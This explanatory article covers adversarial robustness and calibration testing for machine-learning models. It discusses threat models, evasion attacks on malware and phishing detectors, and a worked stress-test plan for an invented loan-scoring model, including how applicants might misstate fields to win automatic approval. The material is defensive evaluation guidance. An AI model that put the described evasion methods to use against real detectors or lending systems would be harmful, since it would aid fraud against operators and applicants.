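# Testing AI robustness under attack, and whether a model's confidence can still be trusted

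## What is tested, and what the terms mean

Robustness testing measures how well an AI system maintains its required performance when its inputs get worse or when someone chooses them to make it fail. It grew out of spam filtering and malware detection, where attackers have a strong incentive to find messages and files that the filter will miss. It now covers image recognition, speech, language models and software agents. Many systems also estimate the probability that an answer is right, and a related question is whether that estimate can be trusted. Designers use it to decide when a machine may act alone and when a person should take over, and it can become inaccurate even if the answers stay right.

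Such failures also happen outside laboratories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, while others used deepfakes, or pictures and videos of somebody else. The taxonomy also describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without sophisticated mathematics.

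### How a system produces an answer

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input reaches it as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, has 28 by 28 pixels and so becomes 784 numbers. A neural network passes these through several layers of arithmetic and ends with one score, $z_k$, for each class $k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

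$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.67, is its confidence. Softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and sum to one, so a tester has to measure whether 67 in 100 answers with this confidence are right.

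A language model works much like a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent therefore reads web pages and files that strangers wrote, and it takes actions as well as writing text.

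Failure is easy to recognise in a classifier, because the tester compares the answer with the correct label. It is much harder to recognise in free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress, and they point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition. Evaluators commonly have another language model judge the output, but it judges less well than people do and may itself be open to attack. Many implementations count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. A tester of language models therefore has to decide what counts as failure before measuring how often it occurs.

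### Degraded inputs, adversarial inputs and the attacker

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system answers correctly. A digit reader that gets 9,800 of 10,000 images right has an accuracy of 98%. Robustness is how far the system keeps its required performance when inputs are degraded or adversarial. If the digit reader has to stay above 95% and still reaches 96% on blurred scans, it is robust to that blur. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, uses the term only for robustness to changes that a malicious person introduces, and leaves noise and changes of setting out of scope. The wider sense suits a tester better because a deployed system may meet both kinds of change, but it is worth checking which sense a test report uses.

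A degraded input is one that noise, blur, typing errors, missing fields or a change of setting has made worse, without anyone intending harm. A stop sign photographed in heavy rain is an example. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make the system fail, such as the same sign after an attacker has put a few black and white stickers on it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the textbook case, in which a network correctly names a panda in one picture but gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Adversarial changes can also be obvious, as in the blurred phishing pages. Blur from a cheap lens makes an input degraded, but the same blur makes it adversarial if a phisher adds it after noticing that it works.

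A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) defines one for the author of a malicious PDF file who wants a detector to classify it as legitimate. The detector counted keywords in the file's structure. Adding an embedded object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The perturbation budget, usually written epsilon (ε), is the largest change the threat model allows, measured by a stated distance. In the PDF example, the distance was the number of keywords added. For images, a common limit for each pixel is a change of 8/255 of its range.

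The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, including its trained weights, whereas a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, for instance through a public web service. NIST calls an attacker between these extremes grey-box. Biggio and colleagues first tested a white-box attacker against a linear malware classifier set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files. The classifier almost always missed the malware after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. They then tested a grey-box attacker, who lacked the trained model and its training data but knew the list of features and the type of algorithm. This attacker also had 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, on which to train a substitute. The attack succeeded only slightly less often, so keeping the weights secret gave the defender very little protection.

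### Average case and worst case

Rain falls on a camera without regard to what the classifier gets wrong. An opponent tries one change after another and keeps the one that works. Performance in the rain is an average-case quantity, and performance against the opponent is a worst-case one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to such tests, write the worst case as

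$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the system, $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer, $D$ the distance and ε the budget. The maximum inside the brackets picks the most damaging allowed change for each input separately, and the expectation outside averages over inputs. An average-case test replaces the maximum with a second average, over random changes.

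The gap between the two can be very large. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the MNIST training images in half, trained small networks on each half and altered the test images in several ways. The rows below are all for one of these networks. Size is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

| Change to the test images | Size | Error |
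|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.4% |
| Chosen against another network, trained on the other half | 0.062 | 5.9% |
| Chosen against this network | 0.058 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Chosen against the other network, then enlarged | 0.1 | 43% |

The 100% error rate is a result of the method, because the experimenters searched for the smallest change that would make the network err on each image. Their finding was how small that change could be. Random noise of the same size hardly changed the error rate. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

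Small changes can fool a classifier partly because their effects add up across many inputs. Take a classifier that multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If random noise moves every pixel by ε up or down, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 28ε, since 28 is the square root of 784. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the score the same way and shift it by 784ε, 28 times as much, without changing any pixel by more than ε. The advantage grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, saw this near-linear behaviour as the main cause of the vulnerability in neural networks too. Rando and colleagues write that the field still does not fully understand why these weaknesses exist, and that robustness even to small,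 bounded changes remains largely unsolved.

Even a large number of random tests can miss a failure that an opponent could find by searching. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. Its results will most likely look the same as those of a system that never fails. By contrast, if a strong opponent cannot break the system within the budget, random changes of that size are unlikely to break it either. But heavy rain or a tilted camera alters many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a system can pass the attack test and still fail in those conditions.

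The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a fair estimate of an average. Finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation, so testers approximate it with the best attack they have. A weak attack then makes a weak system look strong. In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the linear detector. Their output was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the attack, which followed the slope of that output, stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, evasion rose markedly. The problem persists. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that tests of attack algorithms often have methodological flaws, and warns that robustness claims based on an ineffective attack may be invalid.

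Vassilev and colleagues trace research on fooling classifiers back to theoretical work from 1988 and two 2004 papers on getting spam past linear filters. In 2013, Biggio's and Szegedy's groups independently found a general method, which treats the deception as an optimisation problem and uses the model's own mathematics to find how to change the input. Biggio's group altered an image of a "3" so that a classifier read it as a "7", though it only weakly resembled a 7. Szegedy's group changed photographs almost imperceptibly so that a leading image network labelled them all "ostrich", and gave such inputs their usual name, adversarial examples.

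### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a system gives, in numbers or in words, that its answer is right. A classifier may output 0.8; a language model may write "I am about 80% sure". Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration requires

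$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. A single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether that confidence was justified.

Accuracy and calibration can fail independently. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, all at the same confidence:

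| | Confidence matches accuracy | Confidence does not match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly right** | 90 right at 90% confidence: accurate and well calibrated | 90 right at 60% confidence: accurate but underconfident |
| **Often wrong** | 55 right at 55% confidence: inaccurate but well calibrated | 55 right at 95% confidence: inaccurate and overconfident |

An inaccurate but well-calibrated system may still be useful, because a doctor or an operator can treat its low confidence as a signal to take over. An overconfident system doesn't give them that signal. An underconfident system mostly wastes people's effort by sending them cases it would have got right.

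Accuracy and calibration can also diverge in real networks. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same task. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the new one was more accurate but substantially overconfident. During one phase of the larger network's training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Testers therefore have to measure calibration, because they can't infer it from a model's accuracy or age.

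Good calibration on ordinary inputs also doesn't protect a model against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues studied adversarial examples that made models give wrong answers with high confidence. An attacker has good reason to aim for high confidence, because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Other attacks change the model's confidence without changing its answer, so accuracy tests don't detect them.

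### The form of a result

A robustness result should have the form "against this attacker, with this budget, on these inputs, the measure stays above this value". If a part is missing, the claim can be true in some cases and false in others. For example, "accuracy stays above 94% when images change by about 0.06" leaves out the attacker. For the digit network in the table of errors above, the claim is true for random noise and for an attacker who works from the other network, but accuracy is zero against an attacker who has this network's weights.

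A filled-in version might read, "Robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images stays above 50% against an attacker who knows the weights and has a budget of 8/255 per pixel." Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried on each. Tekeste and colleagues advise reporting it next to ordinary accuracy and using the same budget for all systems being compared. For degraded inputs, the kind of disturbance replaces the attacker, and its severity replaces the budget. For calibration error, "above" becomes "below" because lower is better.

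Stating the attacker and the budget also makes it possible to refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack refutes the claim if it stays within the stated budget and pushes the measure below the stated value, even if many earlier attacks failed. An attack that needs twice the budget does not refute it, though it may matter to whoever runs the system. A value based on testing is therefore provisional. Only a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee about every input within a stated distance of a given input, removes this uncertainty, and only for the inputs it covers.

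## Writing the threat model and designing the stress test

A robustness claim specifies an attacker, a budget, a set of inputs and a value, and the tester should settle all four before running any tests. It makes sense to start with the failures that matter and the threat model, then choose conditions and severities, set the pass mark and decide who will carry out the attacks.

### The failures that matter

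In this invented example, a lender uses a model to score loan applications. Each application has 20 fields, such as income, existing debts and time in the current job. The model estimates the probability that the applicant will repay, then answers "will repay" or "will default", whichever is more probable. If its confidence is at least 90%, the system grants or refuses the loan automatically. Otherwise, it sends the application to a human.

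The lender has 10,000 past loans with known outcomes. On its own, the model approves 5,000 of them, 4,750 correctly, and refuses 1,000, 950 correctly. It sends the other 4,000 to staff. This test set already leaves out some of the hardest cases, because applicants the lender turned down have no recorded outcome.

Wrongly granting a loan costs the lender about €6,000. Wrongly refusing one costs it about €600 in lost interest and may cost the applicant much more. A drop in the model's confidence alone can also do damage by sending thousands of extra cases to staff who have time for only 4,500 in every 10,000. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this damage or the difference in cost between the two errors.

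### The threat model

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add two questions to the usual threat model: what input the attacker starts from, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The lender's version could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | An automatic grant for someone who will default |
| Knowledge | The form, the published lending criteria and the system's answers (grant, refuse or refer), but no probabilities |
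| Can change | Stated income by up to 20%, time in job, monthly expenses, housing status, purpose of the loan |
| Cannot change | Age, and the debts and repayment history that come from a credit bureau |
| Queries | 1,000 online quotes |
| Money | Less than €10,000, the size of the largest loan |
| Starting point | Any identity the attacker controls |
| Order of moves | The lender deploys the model, the attacker adapts, and the lender retrains every three months |

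The attacker's goal covers only one kind of error, approving an applicant who will default, because nobody attacks a lender to have a good applicant refused. The list of changeable fields leaves out the loan amount because someone who asks for less may really be able to repay it, and the recorded default would then no longer prove that approving the loan was wrong.

Attacks on tables of data need this kind of list more than attacks on images do. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking models that read such tables, addresses the problem that many attacks produce impossible records, such as ones with contradictory fields. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts four attacks on a peer-to-peer lending model to features that an applicant can change, and repeats the experiment on data from another lender. It still describes its attacks as stylised, and recommends that future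 ones take into account what each field means and how much it can plausibly change.

An attacker's starting point can matter more than the budget. Suppose an attack works on 5% of identities. A fraudster with one identity will usually fail, but a ring with 50 stolen identities has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar distinction between a spammer who must deliver one particular message and one who can deliver any message.

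The order of moves matters because a defender who moves second can train on examples of the attack. If the attacker moves second, the defence has to withstand attacks nobody has yet seen.

Money and labour are the parts of a threat model that researchers most often leave out. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues for threat models based on cost. Of the 88 papers it reviewed on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. Query counts are a poor substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. A query limit also does little to constrain an attacker who can open another account.

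### Three kinds of stress test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a stress test as an attempt to show that a model violates a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave, and describes three kinds of stress test.

A stratified test splits the ordinary test data into groups and compares performance between them. The lender would compare regions and age bands, where it also has legal duties. A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as loans from a recession. A contrastive test compares matched inputs that differ in one detail that should not matter, such as the wording of an employer's name, to check whether the model's answer or confidence changes. Averages can hide these changes, because changes in opposite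 directions cancel out.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores on ordinary tests can behave very differently on stress tests. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and neither did its accuracy on other types of corruption.

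Confidence also varied between copies of the same model. The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training but markedly different calibration on a fifth type. In another experiment, language models fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. But when the team replaced "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman", some copies followed gender stereotypes about jobs much more closely than others.

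These models date from 2020, but later work raises the same problem. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models. If scores vary by about one percentage point between seeds, a one-point lead is likely to be spurious however large the test set is, because extra test cases don't reduce the variation from training. They estimated that variation from datasets with only a few hundred cases and expect it to be smaller in larger datasets.

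Other researchers study sets of models with nearly equal accuracy, called "Rashomon sets". *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) studies people who get different answers from different models in such a set. In lending, a random seed would decide whether such a person gets a loan. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an attack on one model may fail on another, so the operator can switch models. But releasing more varied models also leaks more information about the training data.

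A stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. The lender retrains every three months, so it has to repeat the tests each time, even if the code and the accuracy on ordinary inputs have not changed.

### The test matrix

The lender can fit its plan on one page. In the two attack rows, each attack starts with an honest application that the model did not automatically approve, from someone who defaulted. The attack succeeds if the model automatically approves an altered version of that application.

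| Test | What changes | Severities | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | The tester blanks fields at random | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of 20 fields | With 2 blanks: 93% of automatic grants and 93% of automatic refusals are right, and at most 4,500 in 10,000 cases go to staff |
| Economic shift | Loans come from years with higher unemployment | 1, 2, 4 or 6 points above the training years | At 2 points: the same |
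| Applicants who alter what they can | Applicants misstate changeable fields by following public advice, without queries | 1, 2, 3 or 5 fields | With 3 fields: at most 2% of attack goals succeed |
| Attacker with query access | The attacker searches for the best misstatements | 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries | With 1,000 queries: at most 5% of attack goals succeed |

The tester should run the economic test on real loans from a past downturn where possible. Simulating a downturn by lowering the income field in recent applications is easier, but it keeps the old link between income and repayment. In a real recession, people with the same stated income may default more often. Simulation is still useful for downturns worse than any in the lender's records.

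If the model scores a blank income field more favorably than a low income, applicants will learn to leave the field blank, so the threat model should include that among the attacker's options.

**Setting the pass mark.** The lender should fix these numbers before it sees any results, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose a measure the model happens to pass. It should base them on costs. If 7% of 5,000 automatic grants go wrong, the lender loses €2.1 million, which it has decided it can bear. Grants and refusals need separate marks because one outcome is usually much rarer. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses nine public credit-risk datasets. In the most imbalanced one, the larger class outnumbers the smaller by 20 to 1, so a model that always gave the majority answer would be right about 95% of the time. The lender also needs the limit on cases sent to staff,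 because a model could avoid most errors by referring nearly every case.

**Combining stresses.** The matrix changes one factor at a time, which takes 17 runs and makes it easy to see what caused a failure. It can't reveal stresses that do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose missing fields alone lower accuracy from 95% to 94%, and a downturn alone lowers it from 95% to 93%. If the effects added up, both together would lower it to 92%. But a model without the income field may rely on time in job, which is a poor guide when long-serving workers are also losing their jobs, and accuracy might fall to 85%.

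Testing every severity of those two stresses together takes another 20 runs, and each further stress multiplies the number. A sensible compromise is to test pairs at the pass-mark severity, starting with those that are likely to occur together or that an attacker can cause. The tester can then explore the pairs on which the model does worse than expected.

**Raising the severity.** The test goes well past the pass mark to find where the system breaks. With the pass mark at 2 blank fields, a model that starts failing at 3 and one that starts failing at 12 would both pass, but the first leaves the lender much less room for error.

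Raising the attack budget further also checks whether the test itself works. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the budget, up to the point where attacks always succeed. An attacker who could rewrite all 20 fields could copy an ideal customer's application, so if the attack still failed, the attack code would almost certainly be faulty. A success rate that falls as the budget grows is another sign of a fault, because the attacker can always use less of the budget.

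Developers need to know the kinds of stress and the pass marks, but they should not see the specific loans, combinations of stresses or attack code. Otherwise they can tune the model to the test, even unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained on one attack may overfit to it, so that testing with the same attack overstates its robustness.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how narrow a model's robustness can be by testing the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had then broken within its stated limit on the change to each pixel. When they ignored that limit but altered only the background, the model got every image wrong, although people could still read the digits. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. The defence's claim still held within the stated limit, but a buyer who had seen only the official test would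 have had little idea of the weakness. A hidden test can reveal such weaknesses, but once developers have used it to repair a model, the tester needs a new one.

**Choosing who attacks.** Outsiders are a better choice than the people who built the defence, who, as Carlini and colleagues point out, can easily persuade themselves that it works. The outsiders need a running copy of the whole system, or they may spend most of their time rebuilding it. A team that re-examined a set of published defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Knowledge of the field matters as well as mathematics, so the lender should recruit somebody who has investigated loan fraud. The first- and third-placed teams in the phishing contest both relied only on their expertise in the field.

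### How strong the attacker should be

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and effort a test should give the attacker. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a password, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A trained model is a poor secret because it is slow to replace, and Biggio's grey-box attacker did almost as well with a substitute trained on 100 files.

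The same side wants to give the attacker ample computing power. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, argues that any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps of a search can also run 1,000. He also explains why surviving known attacks proves little. If a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet is changed to shift 14, it defeats anyone who keeps trying 13, but it is just as easy to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports his point. It circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, using attacks adapted to how they worked.

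Gilmer and colleagues object that much of this research defends against attackers who don't exist. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make changes people cannot see, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker alters nothing and just submits ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake. The invented lender automatically granted loans to 250 people who had filled in their forms honestly and later defaulted. A defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

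Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients (the slopes an attacker can use to work out which way to change an input). They stress that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that an attacker must get past, and the early ones block mass querying. However, they concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients. A database of known incidents will also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

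*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detectors can neither see the model's gradients nor query it, and that the practical threat is simple changes made blindly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the same objection by considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The threat of fraud is more than hypothetical, since practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reported semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems.

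The two kinds of test serve different purposes. A test with a fully informed attacker estimates how bad things could get if the model leaked or attackers improved. A test with the attackers seen in practice estimates the losses to expect now, and helps to decide whether a defence is worth buying. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both Gilmer's paper and Carlini's guide, suggests weighing performance with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely. If a defence costs *a* points of accuracy on honest inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones, it pays off in accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

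$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary applications by 1 percentage point and raises it on attacks by 19 is worthwhile if more than 5% of applications are attacks. In a published comparison of image classifiers that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even point for one defence was 7.1%. The lender would also have to weight the errors by their cost.

Much of the dispute goes away if the tester separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues accept that realistic attackers aren't limited to small, bounded changes, but think a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. That is plausible for images but doesn't hold for credit scoring, where an attack may succeed only by altering an applicant's age or repayment history, which the lender gets from sources other than the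 applicant.

So the lender should assume that attackers have ample knowledge and computing power, since they can acquire both, but strictly limit which fields the test lets them alter. It can add a fifth row to the matrix for an attacker who has the model's weights but can misstate only the same five fields. If this attacker succeeds on 60% of goals and the attacker with 1,000 queries succeeds on 4%, the lender passes its own test, but most of its protection depends on keeping the model secret and limiting queries.

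## Testing with degraded inputs

Two rows of the lender's test matrix, missing fields and economic shift, involve no attacker. For rows like these, a tester takes inputs with known answers, degrades them in a controlled way and measures how far performance drops. Researchers developed the method on photographs, and tests of text and tables work in much the same way.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

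*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which many later tests have followed. It takes the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damages them in 15 ways. Three of these corruptions add noise, four add blur, and the rest imitate snow, frost or fog, change the brightness or contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Networks may be trained on other distortions before the test, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 and ask researchers who do so to disclose it.

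The score for one corruption type *c* is its corruption error:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate at severity *s*, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of a reference model, in this case AlexNet, a network from 2012. Dividing by the reference adjusts for the fact that some corruptions, such as fog, are harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over all corruption types. With two types and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

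| | Model's errors, severities 1–5 | Sum | Reference's errors | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60% | 200 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60% | 250 | 80% |
| Brightness | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20% | 80 | 32, 36, 40, 44, 48% | 200 | 40% |

The mCE of 60% means the model makes fewer mistakes than the reference on damaged images, but its performance can still fall more as the images get worse. Suppose the model gets 10% of undamaged images wrong and the reference gets 30% wrong. Over the five severities, blur then adds 150 points of error to the model (200 minus five times 10) and 100 to the reference. The ratio of these increases, called the relative corruption error, is 150% for blur and 60% for brightness. The average is 105%, so the model's performance falls slightly more than the reference's.

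From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mean corruption error (mCE), which is scored relative to AlexNet, fell from 100% to 76.7%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness, which measures how much a network's error rises when images are corrupted.

### How a good score can mislead

A model may score well on corrupted images because its training images resembled them, even if the exact test corruptions were excluded from training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained some classifiers on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. The overlaid images look rather like motion blur, and these classifiers handled motion blur much better than one trained on clean images, although none had trained on it.

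Mintun and colleagues then made ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for an ordinary network, which got 58.1% of the old set and 57.7% of the new set wrong. A network trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to training images, got 49.3% of the old set and 56.6% of the new set wrong, so its lead over the ordinary network shrank from about nine points to one. The best combination of methods also made more errors on the new set, 48.3% compared with 41.0%, but it kept a lead of more than nine points. The team recommends holding back some types of corruption for the final test, just as testers hold back some images.

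Huge collections of web images already contain blurred and noisy pictures, so testers can hardly hold back common corruptions from models trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Modern models' scores had levelled off on a comparable version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new set. However, no camera produces such mosaics. The test measures how a model copes with something new, and testers still need a separate test to learn how it performs in real conditions such as rain.

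An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy under one condition. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 settings of image damage. Of the nine models in the main comparison, Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mean corruption error (mCE) on MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, but in its worst setting its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 61.3%. Across models, the most harmful changes were elastic stretching and resampling artefacts, which software can introduce when it resizes an image. An operator whose software resizes every image badly would face these artefacts all the time, even if the model's average was good.

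How severe a change looked was a poor predictor of how much it lowered scores. Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Testers should therefore include mild conditions and report each condition separately.

Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions with no image. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set that relies more on reasoning. If a model doesn't need the image for most of the questions it answers correctly, a small drop in accuracy on blurred images is weak evidence of robustness.

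### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on degraded inputs too, which is easy to mistake for robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the shifted test, but it has lost 14 points, compared with five for the first.

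Their measure, effective robustness, is accuracy on the shifted test beyond what accuracy on the standard test predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a model with a given standard accuracy. Taori's team estimated it by fitting a line, on transformed axes, to the results of 78 ordinary models. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted test, and those with 90% reach 80%. A model with 80% standard accuracy that scores 75% on the shifted test then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and a model with 90% that scores 76% has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

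A model with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. On one test with video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but that training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. Testers should therefore report the plain accuracies as well. Calculating effective robustness also requires a set of ordinary models for comparison, which a company with a single model in an unusual field may have to train itself.

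Taori and colleagues tested 204 models to see whether effective robustness to artificial corruptions predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of unaltered photographs. The correlation was only 0.24, and for artificial attacks it was −0.05. Some corruptions predicted robustness to real shifts better than others, but none did so consistently. These results are another reason to test on real degraded inputs where possible.

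### Checking that the right answer has not changed

A wrong answer on a damaged input counts against the system only if the original label still applies. With photographs, people can check whether it does. Li's team showed 19 people distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 classes.

Saxena's team flipped images and inverted their colours but kept the questions the same. A horizontal flip changes the answer to "What is on the left?", and inversion changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" The measured drops were 6.9 points for the flip and 10.1 for inversion, but part of each may come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

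A typing error is usually harmless in an ordinary word but can change the answer if it falls in a number, a formula or the word "not". In *Brittlebench*, a test of language models with altered prompts, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) kept typing errors out of equations. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) added them only to the natural-language part of each problem, leaving program code and answer-format markers intact.

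For the riskiest changes, Romanou's team had three experts and a language model check whether the question could still be answered in the same way. The model checked 2,400 altered questions and flagged only five that could not, for example because the change had affected a phrase such as "greater than". But it disagreed with the experts in 6% of cases, so the true number may be higher.

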